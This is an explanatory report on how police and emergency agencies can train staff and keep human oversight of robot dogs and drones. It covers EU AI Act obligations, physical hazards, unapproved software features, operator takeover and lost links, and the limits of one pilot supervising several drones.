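Whether a robot is high-risk depends mostly on what an agency uses its software for. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Matching faces to names falls under biometrics, and the Act prohibits most live matching by police in public places. The law-enforcement entries include assessing how reliable evidence is and how likely someone is to commit a crime. Another entry covers software that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services, so a system that automatically chooses which calls get a drone could be high-risk. The list doesn't include climbing stairs or streaming video to an operator.

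The Act can also treat AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of a regulated product. The Omnibus narrowed this category to components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, excluding functions meant only for convenience or automation. Mondaq also reports that AI built into products under the EU's machinery law is no longer directly subject to the high-risk rules. Software that stops a patrol robot before it hits a child would therefore probably come under machinery law, while facial recognition on the same robot would presumably still be high-risk.

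The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties as well. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) give the same dates:

| Provision | Main duty | Applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 4 | Support the AI literacy of staff | Already, since February 2, 2025 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses listed in Annex III | Make oversight possible and assign competent people to it | From December 2, 2027 |
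| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as lifts | The same | From August 2, 2028 |

A police force that buys a robot now will probably still own it in December 2027. High-risk systems already in use by then generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly. However, Legal 500 notes a separate rule for systems intended for public authorities, so the force should not count on that exemption. Training the robot's overseers to the Article 26 standard from the start would be simpler.

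### Physical safety

Everyone who works near a robot needs some safety training, including officers who never operate one. The NYPD tells staff to keep a safe clearance, give the robot right of way and not approach while it is moving or handling an object, but it does not specify a distance. An agency should set one for each model, because officers in a crowded hallway will each interpret "safe clearance" differently.

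Pinch points are gaps between moving parts that can trap a finger, loose clothing or hair. The NYPD says manufacturers cannot remove them all without making the robot less mobile or stable. Switching the robot off doesn't remove the danger, since a joint can still move under gravity. Officers lifting the robot into a van may be most at risk, so the course should include loading and unloading.

Stairs, slopes, slippery floors, cords, bright obstacles and incorrectly mounted attachments can all make a robot fall. According to the policy, a robot that suddenly falls stays mostly in the same place, which may be true on a flat floor but is not a safe assumption on a staircase. The supervisor should therefore clear the stairs below before the robot starts to climb.

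A fall can also damage the battery. The manufacturer warns against dropping, crushing, puncturing or submerging it. The NYPD considers a fire extremely unlikely under normal conditions of use, but those don't include a fall down a flight of stairs. The administrator should have a rule that takes the battery out of service after a hard fall until a qualified person has inspected it, and should keep other manufacturers' chargers out of the equipment room.

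Bystanders have had no training. A frightened resident might try to push past the robot, and a child might try to pet it. The operator is watching a screen and may not see someone approaching from the side, so the supervisor should assign another officer to keep people back.

The policy also says that only trained operators should switch the robots on or off. This is sensible in normal use, but it could delay help if a robot traps someone's hand while the operator is in another room. An agency should ask the manufacturer what the nearest person should do in that situation, then teach that to everyone who works beside the robot.

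New York's law requires the police to search for evidence of physical hazards every year, including on the internet, and to add what they find to the policy. The administrator should also tell instructors about new hazards, because few officers will reread the policy to look for them.

### Who needs to learn what

The matrix below is a starting point for an agency with a robot dog. People in all three roles need some knowledge of every topic, but they have to apply it differently.

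| Topic | Operator | Authorising supervisor | Administrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted purposes | Refuse a prohibited task | Decide whether a request fits the policy | Disable prohibited functions |
| Warrants and emergencies | Stay within the order | Judge whether there is an emergency, and get a warrant if not | Keep the recorded reason |
| Force | Refuse an improper order | Recognise indirect force, such as blocking a door | Keep unapproved attachments off the robot |
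| Withdrawal | Stop the robot when something looks wrong | End the deployment when its reason ends | Take faulty robots out of service |
| Accounts and permissions | Use a personal login | Check that the operator is qualified | Open, limit and close accounts |
| Operating limits and updates | Explain what has changed on the screen | Know which functions remain off limits | Test updates and compare them with the policy |
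| Recording and retention | Know whether the robot is recording | Know what the agency must keep | Set and check recording and deletion |
| Vendor access | Report unexpected remote activity | Know whom to call if the vendor stops the robot | Grant access for one job, then remove it |
| Training records | Report missed practice | Refuse to send out an unqualified operator | Keep dates, scores and expiry warnings |
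| Physical safety | Keep the robot clear of people | Assign someone to manage bystanders | Manage batteries, inspections and hazard notices |

A supervisor could cover this material in roughly six hours and an administrator in roughly eight, spending much of that time on the real software. The supervisor's test could consist of 12 invented requests, with two minutes to decide each one and explain the decision. As in the operators' tests, some of the alarming requests should be permissible. If one person in a small agency holds two roles, that person needs both courses, and a colleague should check any deployment that the same person requests and approves.

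### An update that nobody approved

Suppose the manufacturer of a department's robot dog releases a software update. According to the release notes, the update fixes a security flaw in the radio link, improves the battery gauge and adds a feature called "explore", which lets the robot search a floor by itself and mark on a map where it detects people. Under the department's policy, as under New York's, an operator directs the robot's movements.

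The administrator has turned off automatic installation and tests the update on one robot that is not on call. "Explore" is on by default, and its button is where the stairs button used to be. The department's table of functions doesn't include Explore, so the policy needs a rule that every new function stays off until the agency has classified it.

Rejecting the whole update would leave the radio link vulnerable. The best option is to install it with "explore" disabled on every account, then have a second person confirm that no operator can turn it on. If the manufacturer can't separate the feature from the security fix, the administrator has to take the problem to a supervisor. They might keep the old software and limit the robots to low-risk jobs, or stop using the robots until the manufacturer finds a solution. Either way, the operators need to know about the moved button before their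 next callout.

In New York, the department would then have to decide how to classify the change. The New York City Council exempted routine updates, but only if they don't materially alter surveillance functions or capabilities, and marking people on a map surely does. The department would need at least an addendum to its policy, because it would be using the robot in a way it had not disclosed. It might need a whole new policy, since the law gives "cameras attached to autonomous robots" as an example of a distinct technology. A new policy must be published 90 days before use, while the law sets no waiting period for an addendum. A department that wants people to comment before the robot enters their homes should therefore treat the feature as a new technology.

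According to the California Department of Justice, police in the state need their governing body's approval before equipment is used for a purpose, in a manner or by a person that the body has not already approved. If the policy describes an operator steering the robot, letting it explore by itself is almost certainly a new manner of use. In the EU, the administrator would check whether the feature identifies people or only detects them, and whether the update changes the instructions for use.

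On Friday night, a team is searching a warehouse for an armed burglar. A sergeant who has seen the manufacturer's video of the "explore" feature asks for it, and the administrator could enable it from home in a minute. A faster search might find the man before he escapes, but nobody in the department has tested how often the feature misses a person behind a pallet, and officers will walk into any area that the map shows as empty. The supervisor refuses and records the request, and the operator manually controls the robot to search the warehouse.

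## Monitoring a robot and taking over from it

An operator who steers a robot through a warehouse by hand has to look where it is going. On a longer search, the operator is more likely to mark a route on a map and let the robot walk it. The operator then has little to do except watch, and people tend to miss things when nothing needs correcting.

Suppose a gas alarm goes off at night in a warehouse that stores swimming-pool chemicals, and one worker has not come out. The fire department sends in a robot dog with a camera and a loudspeaker. The operator sits in a vehicle outside and marks a route up and down the aisles. From start to finish, the job looks like this:

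| Step | What the operator must see | What the operator must do | What failure looks like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-use checks | Battery charge, a clean lens, the active mode and the lost-link setting | Press stop while the robot is walking, and measure the video delay | The first real test of the stop button comes in an emergency |
| Briefing | A floor plan showing people, hazards and likely dead spots for radio | Repeat the purpose, the end point and the no-go areas | The operator knows the route but not who is missing |
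| Launch | The robot itself as well as the screen | Check that the map matches the building | The robot enters the wrong aisle and the operator takes it for a detour |
| Monitoring | Position, live video, mode, battery and link | Say what should appear before the robot turns each corner | The operator is looking at the screen but can't say which aisle it shows |
| Alert | The cause of the alert and the video behind it | Stop the robot, then check the alert | The operator obeys or dismisses the alert without looking |
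| Takeover | Confirmation that manual control is active | Say "I have control", then steer | The operator pushes the stick while the robot is still following its route |
| Return to automation | The robot's new position, the remaining route and the active safety functions | Correct the route and watch the first few metres | The robot heads straight back into the hazard |
| Recovery | A clear way out and enough charge to use it | Watch the robot all the way back, then save the log | The robot walks into somebody at the door |

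### Before the robot goes in

Measuring the video delay takes about a minute. One person holds a phone running a stopwatch in front of the robot's camera, and another photographs the phone and the operator's tablet together. If the phone shows 12.8 seconds and the tablet shows 12.5, the picture is 0.3 seconds old. The delay may grow when there are walls between the robot and the operator, so a measurement taken in a car park is a minimum.

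The briefing has to cover what the camera doesn't show. In *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025) asked 22 emergency workers in eight countries what they most need to know. The answers included the locations of people and hazards, the distance to an object, which paths are open, and where the nearest medical centre is. One respondent stressed the distance to dangers such as a gas tank, which is hard to judge from a single camera. Junior responders mostly wanted to know about objects, locations and risks, while senior ones cared more about risks and the wider situation. An operator and a supervisor may therefore want different information from the same video, and they should agree beforehand what the operator will report.

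Sixteen respondents said they used cameras to understand a scene, sixteen said they talked to people there, and sixteen said they went to look for themselves. Nobody can safely enter a warehouse full of gas to look, but a colleague of the missing man may know that he was restacking drums in aisle 6.

The respondents were real emergency workers, which is rare in this field. But the researchers recruited them through their own contacts, and most had a favourable view of robots. The survey also recorded only opinions, so it did not measure whether people with this information make better decisions.

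### Why people who only watch respond late

A person who is only watching a robot doesn't have to predict what it will do next, so they may not recognise a wrong turn. Researchers call this being out of the loop. In *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review for the research organisation MITRE, Gawron (2019) quotes Kaber and Endsley's list of its consequences: people miss changes, trust the computer too much, lose situation awareness and get worse at manual control.

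Much of the evidence comes from aviation. Jones and Endsley examined 143 incident reports from 1986 to 1992, and according to Gawron, the most common failure of situation awareness was a failure to monitor, usually because of distraction by another task. Such reports cover only incidents that somebody chose to report, so an agency can't use them to estimate how often these failures happen.

Experiments can show whether the automation itself is the cause. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes one with 80 students at a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half had a computer aid that announced the events. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

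The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct reading was on the same screen. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%.

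Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, so removing the aid would not have improved overall performance. The aid may be a good trade-off if every event matters equally, but the events in the warehouse do not, because one of them is a man on the floor.

A second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Three of them made no significant difference: adding a second person, telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions, and putting the word "Verify" on the screen. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

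The second person in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, so the result doesn't rule out that a partner with no other task would help. But it is a reason not to count two people at one screen as two independent checks. In the warehouse, the second operator could track the robot on a paper floor plan and say which aisle should come next. That would at least give them a different way to notice a mistake.

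Not every experiment has found this kind of complacency. In *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience* (2012), Williams, a researcher at the US Federal Aviation Administration, had 16 pilots and 16 non-pilots fly a simulated drone for about 40 minutes. Some gave the drone headings and altitudes, while others monitored an automatic route. Williams expected those monitoring to respond more slowly to failures, but they did not. Piloting experience also made no difference to how people responded to an engine failure.

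This weakens the claim that automation always makes people inattentive, but it isn't strong evidence that a patrol guard will stay alert. Williams had told the participants to expect failures, and four occurred in 40 minutes. The group was also so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference. The experiments on diagnostic aids described earlier used a different task and found the same two errors as Skitka.

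Better automation may make matters worse. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review of decades of this research, describes an "automation conundrum": the more reliable a system becomes, the less the people overseeing it know about what is happening, and the less likely they are to be able to take over. An operator has less reason to watch a robot that goes wrong once a year than one that goes wrong every night.

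One response is to automate less of the task, since a person who keeps some part of it may stay better informed. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment in which 30 people worked at several levels of shared control. The robot in the warehouse could walk one aisle at a time and wait for the operator to order the next. If each pause lasts five seconds, twelve aisles take a minute longer, and the operator has to know where the robot is at each pause.

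*Attune* (2026), a paper on the attention of people who monitor robots remotely, cites earlier findings that how a robot presents its autonomy affects the operator's situation awareness, and that poor interfaces draw attention to the wrong things. An operator who can see the robot's planned path on the map has a chance to object before the robot follows it.

### What a warning adds

Sound can help people notice a failure. In the drone experiment by Williams, the engine reading turned red when the engine failed, and participants had to press a recovery button. Everyone responded within five seconds when they heard an alarm and engine noise, but 25% did not when there was no sound. The results don't show whether the alarm or the engine noise made the difference. Sound did not improve responses when the drone's steering failed.

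A warning can also specify what has changed. Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, with 16 university staff and students in a simulated disaster area. A wheeled robot followed a preset route while the participant looked for victims and took over whenever it seemed necessary. To keep participants busy, the researchers also had them judge whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes were identical or mirror images.

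Each person did two five-minute runs. In one, the screen also showed scores for signs of human activity (such as scattered belongings), radiation, and interference with the robot's laser sensor, and a warning sounded when a score rose. The researchers analysed data from 14 people, excluding one who refused to use the automation at all and another who had not followed the instructions.

With the scores, participants switched control modes faster when the situation changed (p = 0.040). They also reported a lighter workload and more confidence in their understanding of the scene, but they did not find significantly more victims or do better on the shapes.

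These results are promising but weak. Ruan and colleagues compared 12 measures, and with that many comparisons one or two can look significant by chance. A strict correction would divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by 12, giving about 0.004, and none of the three improvements would pass. The researchers did not apply a correction because they regarded the study as exploratory. The warning sound also seems to have come only with the scores, so a plain beep might have worked as well.

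Some participants waited for the three-second warning sound to finish before they took control. This accidental finding may be the researchers' most useful one for a fire department. They suggest vibrating the joystick as well as playing the sound. In the survey of emergency workers, four of the 22 said they currently received information by vibration, and 11 wanted to.

Twenty survey respondents also gave figures for how accurate such information would have to be. On average, they wanted 74.6% accuracy before they would trust it and 67.8% before they would find it useful. An agency should not put these numbers in a purchase contract, because accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well software finds people. If people are present in two rooms out of 100, software that always reports an empty room is right 98% of the time but finds nobody. The contract needs separate limits for missed people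 and for false alerts, which cause their own problems on long patrols. One respondent made the more practical request to be told how reliable the information is, whatever the figure.

### How far the robot walks before it stops

At 3.5 miles per hour, a fast walking pace, a robot dog covers 1.56 metres every second. If the operator takes three seconds to notice a problem and two more to decide and press stop, and transmitting the video and the command adds half a second in total, the robot walks for 5.5 seconds, or about 8.6 metres, before it receives the command.

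The times are assumptions, and a team should replace them with its own. They are not unreasonably slow, though. In the drone experiment, a quarter of the participants who had no sound took more than five seconds to press a button beside a red number.

Now suppose the robot comes round the end of a rack and the missing worker is lying five metres ahead. The robot might treat his legs as a low obstacle and try to step over them. It will reach him in 3.2 seconds. The table compares some ways to stop it sooner:

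| Arrangement | Seconds before the robot gets the order | Distance walked | Does the order arrive in time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 mph, no alert | 5.5 | 8.6 m | No |
| 3.5 mph, with an alert that the operator notices in one second | 3.5 | 5.5 m | No |
| The same alert, but the operator waits for a three-second tone to end | 5.5 | 8.6 m | No |
| The same alert, and a rule to stop first and decide afterwards | 2.0 | 3.1 m | Yes, with 1.9 m left |
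| 1.75 mph, no alert | 5.5 | 4.3 m | Yes, with 0.7 m left |
| 1.75 mph, with the alert | 3.5 | 2.7 m | Yes, with 2.3 m left |
| 3.5 mph, and the robot stops itself 0.3 seconds after detecting him | 0.3 | 0.5 m | Yes, if it detects him |

The fourth row assumes that the rule cuts the operator's decision time from two seconds to half a second. The operator can press the button before working out whether the shape is a man or a tarpaulin, because the robot can stand still while they find out.

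The robot also needs some distance to stop, which the table leaves out. To keep a full metre in reserve without any alert, it could travel no more than four metres in 5.5 seconds, a speed of about 1.6 mph.

Slowing down is the only change in the table that works even if the software fails to recognise the worker. However, it lengthens the search, and a man breathing chlorine has little time. Halving the speed for the whole search doubles the walking time. Halving it only for the first five metres after each corner adds about 3.2 seconds per corner, or 38 seconds over twelve corners, and still protects people where the camera gives the least notice.

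Automatic stopping reduces stopping distance the most. If a robot can detect a person well enough to sound an alert, it makes sense for the robot to stop as well, unless stopping would be dangerous, such as in a traffic lane. But the operator may have to switch off obstacle avoidance to get through smoke, which may also disable the automatic stop. The operator should lower the speed limit first.

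### Who should start the takeover

Intervening sooner isn't always better. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 staff and doctoral students from Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, to supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. The robot got stuck in three tunnels and ignored an unexplored branch in the fourth. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to go to, which ended the run. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

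The 11 novices intervened earlier than the 11 people with some experience and the five with a lot. The two more experienced groups waited until closer to the reference point, which for a stuck robot came after ten seconds without progress. The robot explored more of the tunnels after their interventions than it did when left alone, but it did not do significantly better after the novices' interventions. The novices were still about as confident as the most experienced group (7.0 out of 10 compared with 6.8), although only 19 people answered that question.

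Jiang and colleagues seem to have analysed the 108 runs, four by each of 27 people, as if they were independent. One person's four runs probably resemble each other, so the differences between groups look more certain than they are. Five people are also too few to represent experienced operators, and none of the participants was responding to an emergency.

Waiting also did no harm in these tunnels beyond the lost time. It makes sense when a robot is standing in front of a pallet, since the robot may find its own way round in ten seconds, but not when it is walking towards a person or the edge of a loading dock. An operator could therefore give a stationary robot time and stop a moving one as soon as its path looks wrong.

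Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help, and the preference seemed strongest among novices. A request can alert an operator who has looked away, but a robot can only ask about problems its software detects. In the tunnel with the unexplored branch, the robot went back down a longer passage it had already covered. Nothing was blocking it, so it had no obvious reason to ask for help, and only a few participants noticed. Even so, the robot explored more of that tunnel by itself than it did after people intervened.

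Each method therefore covers a weakness of the other. The operator should always be able to take over without waiting for a request, and the robot should stop and request help when it makes no progress. An agency that relies on requests alone will miss mistakes that look like normal walking.

A robot's request for help also has to include what has happened, because the operator may have been looking elsewhere. "Stopped in aisle 6, path blocked, two attempts failed, battery 40%" is more useful than "Assistance required", which leaves the operator to work out the problem from a picture of a metal rack. If nobody answers, the robot should stay where it is unless the supervisor has already approved another action.

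To take over from a robot, the operator should stop it, confirm that manual control is active, and look around with the camera before steering. On some robots, releasing the stick may let the automatic route resume, so an operator who puts the tablet down to use the radio could start the robot walking again.

### When the link drops

No takeover is possible without a link, so the lost-link setting has to suit the place the robot is in:

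| Lost-link setting | When it works | When it is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | The robot is on a level floor and nobody needs to get past | The robot is blocking an exit, or standing in a spill or near a fire |
| Return | The robot has just walked the route and nothing on it has changed | A fire door has closed, firefighters have come in behind it, or it would carry chemicals out to people without masks |
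| Continue | The dead spot is short and there is nobody ahead | The missing worker is ahead and nobody can stop the robot from reaching him |

Stopping is the most sensible default for a robot dog indoors, because a stationary robot is easy to predict. A drone can't stay stopped in the air for long because hovering drains its battery, so its settings also need to include when it will land or fly home. If it flies home, it needs to fly high enough to clear the roofs on the way.

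The robot also needs a set time to wait without a signal before it treats the link as lost and stops. At 3.5 mph, it walks another 3.1 metres during a two-second wait and 7.8 metres during a five-second wait. A very short wait would make it stop at every brief interruption, so the administrator should test a few values in a building with thick walls.

The right setting can change during a deployment. At the start of the warehouse search, returning is reasonable because the aisles behind the robot are empty. When firefighters get ready to go in, the operator should switch the setting from "return" to "stop" while the link still works.

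Links can also fail partially. The video may freeze while commands still get through, and a frozen picture of an empty aisle looks just like a live one. A running clock, generated on the robot and shown in the video, lets the operator see that the picture has frozen. As soon as the clock freezes, the operator should press stop and warn everyone that the robot may not have received the command.

When the link comes back, the robot should wait for a new order, because an operator who tapped "forward" six times during the outage doesn't want it to carry out all six. The delay may also be longer than before, so the operator can first test it with a small movement, such as turning the camera, and see how long the picture takes to change before walking the robot further.

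### Handing back control and getting the robot out

Suppose the operator stops the robot two metres from the worker and speaks to him through the loudspeaker, and the worker moves a hand. The supervisor sends in firefighters with breathing apparatus. Then the worker's colleagues outside realise that a delivery driver is missing too, so the robot has to search the remaining aisles.

If the operator presses "resume", the robot may take the shortest path to the next point on its route, and the worker is lying across that path. The operator should drive the robot around him by hand, or back out if there isn't room, then draw a new route from the next aisle. Any safety function that was off during the takeover has to be back on before the robot starts walking, and the operator should read the active mode aloud so the second operator can check it.

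The robot finds nobody else, and the driver turns up in his cab. The firefighters are now carrying the worker out through the only open door. The robot should sit at the side of an aisle, well clear of them, until they have gone, because walking it out at once would put it between the stretcher and the exit.

By the time the robot is walking out, the operator has been watching for 40 minutes and the urgent part is over. A commander wants the video, someone else wants to know what the robot detected in aisle 9, and the robot is heading towards a doorway full of people. When pilots in the aviation reports failed to monitor, the usual reason was that another task had distracted them. The second operator can handle these requests while the first brings the robot to a marked spot outside the door, where a firefighter in protective clothing rinses it before anyone picks it up.

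## One person supervising several robots

In the warehouse search, two operators looked after one robot dog, but police drone programmes are moving towards multi-drone operation, in which one remote pilot is responsible for several drones in flight at once. US agencies that fly drones beyond the pilot's sight have normally needed a pilot for each drone. By the end of March 2026, 14 organisations had FAA permission to let one pilot fly up to four drones at once.

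### The approvals and their conditions

The Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department was the first to receive approval for the X10, a drone made by Skydio, in September 2025. According to the company's announcement, Player and Stoltz's *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* ("BVLOS" means beyond visual line of sight), the New York Power Authority, a utility, followed in January 2026, and 12 public safety agencies followed in March, including the police in New York, San Francisco and Omaha. Skydio's chief executive was still promoting expansion without an operator for every drone in August, according to Lawrence's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026).

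Las Vegas shows why departments want one person to supervise several robots. Its drone programme has 13 rooftop docks and made more than 10,000 flights in 2025, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site. That is about 27 flights a day. If each lasted 20 minutes, the drones would fly for a total of nine hours a day across all 13 docks, so a pilot assigned to a single dock would spend nearly the whole shift waiting.

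DroneXL pointed out that Skydio's announcement did not include the conditions of the waivers. The FAA's FAQ, *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025), describes the standard public safety waiver as of July 2025. The waiver allowed one drone per pilot, and the FAA judged requests for more case by case. Most agencies relied on flying low, usually no higher than 200 feet, where crewed aircraft are rare. They also needed a flashing light and a receiver to pick up the positions that other aircraft broadcast.

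The standard waiver doesn't require a second person to watch the sky, but the pilot must still avoid other aircraft, including any that broadcast no signal, and a pilot flying four drones must do so around each one. An agency should therefore ask for the full text of a multi-drone waiver before it plans its staffing, and check whether the waiver requires a second crew member, extra tests or rest breaks. It could also ask the FAA for an earlier example. Ljungren (2024), an executive at the drone-safety consultancy Anzen Unmanned, cites waiver 107W-2023-01262, issued to the security company Asylon.

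Skydio calls the FAA's new process streamlined, and DroneXL takes this to mean that the agency no longer judges each application separately. But Zoldi's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* reports that FAA officials told a public safety drone conference they still review public safety requests case by case. They typically allow about four drones per pilot, depending on the automation, the mission and what people can manage. Both accounts could be true if the FAA has standardised the paperwork but still examines each system.

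Applicants have to show that going from one drone to three doesn't make a midair collision or an injury on the ground more likely. Taken literally, this means cutting the risk per drone-hour by two-thirds, because three drones together fly three times as many hours as one. The FAA may instead mean the risk of each flight, so applicants should find out whether the requirement applies to each flight or to the total.

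### What the software is supposed to take over

Skydio's case for four drones is that its software does most of the flying. The pilot's job becomes "orchestration", in the company's word. Four features are supposed to make this possible:

| Feature | How it should reduce the work | What the pilot still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared map | Shows every drone, the boundaries it must respect and nearby aircraft that broadcast their position | Notice which drone needs attention and remember why it is there |
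| Automatic routing | Flies each drone around terrain and buildings to its destination | Choose the destination, and notice if it is wrong |
| Fleet-wide commands | Pause, lower or bring back every drone with one click | Decide whether the same command is safe for all of them |
| Separate emergency responses | Bring back a drone with a low battery or a lost link while the others carry on | Find out what happened and cover the call it has left |

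Player and Stoltz give two examples from drone-as-first-responder programmes. When a drone's battery runs low during a long incident, the pilot can send another to replace it. When a new call arrives as an earlier one is ending, the pilot can launch a second drone while the first flies home by itself. Both seem manageable, because one of the drones is only travelling. Watching four live incidents would be much harder, although the four-drone limit allows that too.

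These are a manufacturer's claims, and the announcement includes no measurements of pilot performance. DroneXL adds that one drone's emergency does not make the pilot lose track of the others. The software may well handle each emergency separately, but the pilot can still spend a minute watching only the drone that is descending by parachute.

Fleet-wide commands, such as pausing every drone at once, also need care. Pausing is fine for a drone above an empty street, but one in the path of a rescue helicopter has to move. After the helicopter has gone, the pilot has to restart the drones one at a time. If each restart takes 30 seconds, the fourth drone uses battery hovering for another 90 seconds before the pilot can restart it.

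For the most urgent problems, the drone should act without waiting for the pilot. Crewed aviation traditionally allows one second to recognise a problem and three to respond, according to Ljungren's *Final Report for Piloting Multiple, Simultaneous UAS BVLOS* (2023), on an FAA-funded project. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 60 metres in those four seconds. If the pilot first spends 30 seconds on another drone, the distance grows to 510 metres. The project's drones descended automatically when they detected another aircraft's broadcast. Skydio's announcement presents descent as a pilot command, so a buyer should ask whether the X10 can also descend on its own.

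### Calculating how many drones one pilot can handle

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle the fan-out. Suppose a drone is watching a closed street. The pilot can leave it for 120 seconds, its neglect time, before it needs another check. Each check takes 30 seconds, its interaction time. While the first drone looks after itself, the pilot has time to check 120 ÷ 30 = 4 others before going back to it. Adding the first drone gives the formula:

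Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5

The pilot also loses time between drones. If each check takes another 20 seconds, perhaps to wait for a reply on the radio or make sense of a new picture, each drone takes up 50 seconds. The fan-out falls to 120 ÷ 50 + 1 = 3.4. Rounding down, this pilot should have three drones, one fewer than the FAA has allowed.

Even the original figure of five drones would take up all of the pilot's time, because each drone needs 30 seconds of attention out of every 150, or 20%. The drones would also have to need attention exactly one at a time, which doesn't happen in real incidents.

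With four drones, each needing attention 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, the chance that none needs it at a given moment is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The chance that exactly one does is 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³, which is also 41%. For the remaining 18% of the time, or nearly 11 minutes in every hour, at least two drones need the pilot at once. The same calculation for other numbers gives:

| Drones | Overlap if each needs attention 20% of the time | Overlap if each needs attention 10% of the time |
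| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 10% | 3% |
| 4 | 18% | 5% |
| 6 | 34% | 11% |

With four drones, halving the attention each one needs cuts the share of time when two or more need the pilot at once from 18% to 5%. Removing one drone cuts it only to 10%. Better automation can therefore help more than a smaller fleet, provided it reduces the attention each drone needs. The true percentages would be slightly higher, because a drone that has to wait for the pilot keeps needing attention until its turn.

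Problems that affect every drone at once are a bigger concern. These could be a thunderstorm, a mobile network fault, a helicopter crossing the city or a fault in the software all the drones run. If each drone needed the pilot 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, all four would need the pilot at once only 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the time, or about six seconds an hour. If a shared problem affects all of them 5% of the time, they will all need the pilot at once for at least three minutes an hour, which is also when a late response is most likely to matter.

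### Tests with pilots and police

Experiments have often found that people perform worse as they supervise more vehicles, partly because switching between vehicles slows them down. The number they can manage depends on the automation and the task, so a result from one system doesn't transfer directly to another.

The FAA-funded project that Ljungren describes began with a stricter calculation than fan-out. The team listed every task a pilot had to do for one drone, along with its duration and deadline. They then combined the timelines of several drones, assuming that the pilot could do only one task at a time and had to restart any task that an alert interrupted. They calculated that a pilot could supervise at most six drones and still check every aircraft and its surroundings on time. Using deadlines makes sense for safety because a pilot who is fast enough on average can still miss one.

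Seven pilots flew up to six simulated drones in 26 scenarios. The problems they faced included lost links, a failed monitor, lightning, nearby aircraft and a pilot who became unable to continue. All seven achieved their goals with six drones, and flight tests followed. Unplanned air traffic added to the workload, but the team judged it manageable.

This result is encouraging for the system tested, but Asylon built both the system and the simulator and supplied most of the pilots, though Purdue University helped analyse the human-factors results. The flight tests used only two or three real drones at a time and simulated the rest, and all the real flights were in daylight. With seven successes out of seven, the 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate among similar pilots is only about 65%.

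Each drone flew a planned security patrol at its own site, well away from the others, so they could not collide. This made the conditions easier in an important way than police work, where a pilot may have two drones over the same car crash.

Ljungren's pilots also had a separate panel for each drone, spread across six monitors, whereas Skydio uses one interface. Scheff and colleagues warn that controlling a whole fleet from one interface creates a different mental load, so the six-drone result gives little support to Skydio's approach. Because Ljungren co-authored Scheff's report, its favourable summary of the project isn't an independent check.

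Scheff and colleagues mention a much higher ratio at Wing, a delivery company that assigns 16 drones to each operator. Wing's drones are small and highly automated, and its operators don't have to interpret live video of a standoff, so police shouldn't treat 16 as a target. A second FAA-sponsored project is closer to what police need because it examines how skilled a pilot must be to handle several drones. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements for Multi-UAS Components* reviews earlier studies to support that project.

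In two studies from 2026, researchers asked police about fleets of ground robots. *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (Zhou, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes software that the researchers developed with six agencies to search patrol videos for 38 kinds of event. They filmed 20 patrols with 22 actors. On a score that combines missed events and false alarms, the software did 15% better than Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose Google model, and 23% better at night. Nine professionals said it reduced the work of reviewing video, but they worried about false alarms and privacy.

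Zhou and colleagues conclude that software like this can let one operator supervise several robots effectively. That goes beyond their evidence, because a software benchmark and interviews can't measure how quickly an operator notices a problem with one robot, or how much slower the same person is when supervising four.

In the other study, *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (Zhou, Twardy and colleagues, 2026), eight officers from five Virginia departments discussed how they might use a fleet to find a missing person, for example with three robots in a residential area. The study used no actual robots. The officers expected a fleet to help divide searchers between competing theories of where the person had gone, plan routes and keep everyone informed, and they hoped it would reduce fatigue. These are mostly the incident commander's problems, so a fleet that helps the commander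 could still overload the person watching its cameras.

Earlier work reviewed in Zhou and colleagues' search study gives a reason to expect this. In disaster drills, responders spent a disproportionate amount of time working out what a robot was doing and how its camera view matched the scene. An operator with four robots has to do that again after every switch between them, which is the kind of waiting that reduced the fan-out from five to 3.4.

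An agency also shouldn't count the two studies as independent support. Several researchers worked on both, and three participants in the first study are probably the same officers as three in the second, because their ranks and departments match and each has one more year of service in the second.

### Crews that share a fleet

Communication demands may contribute more to overload than the number of drones does. According to McNabb, a NASA working group reported that these demands affect workload and performance most. A pilot whose three drones need little attention could still be overloaded if three sergeants are asking questions on different radio channels. Having a second person handle the radio might help more than removing a drone.

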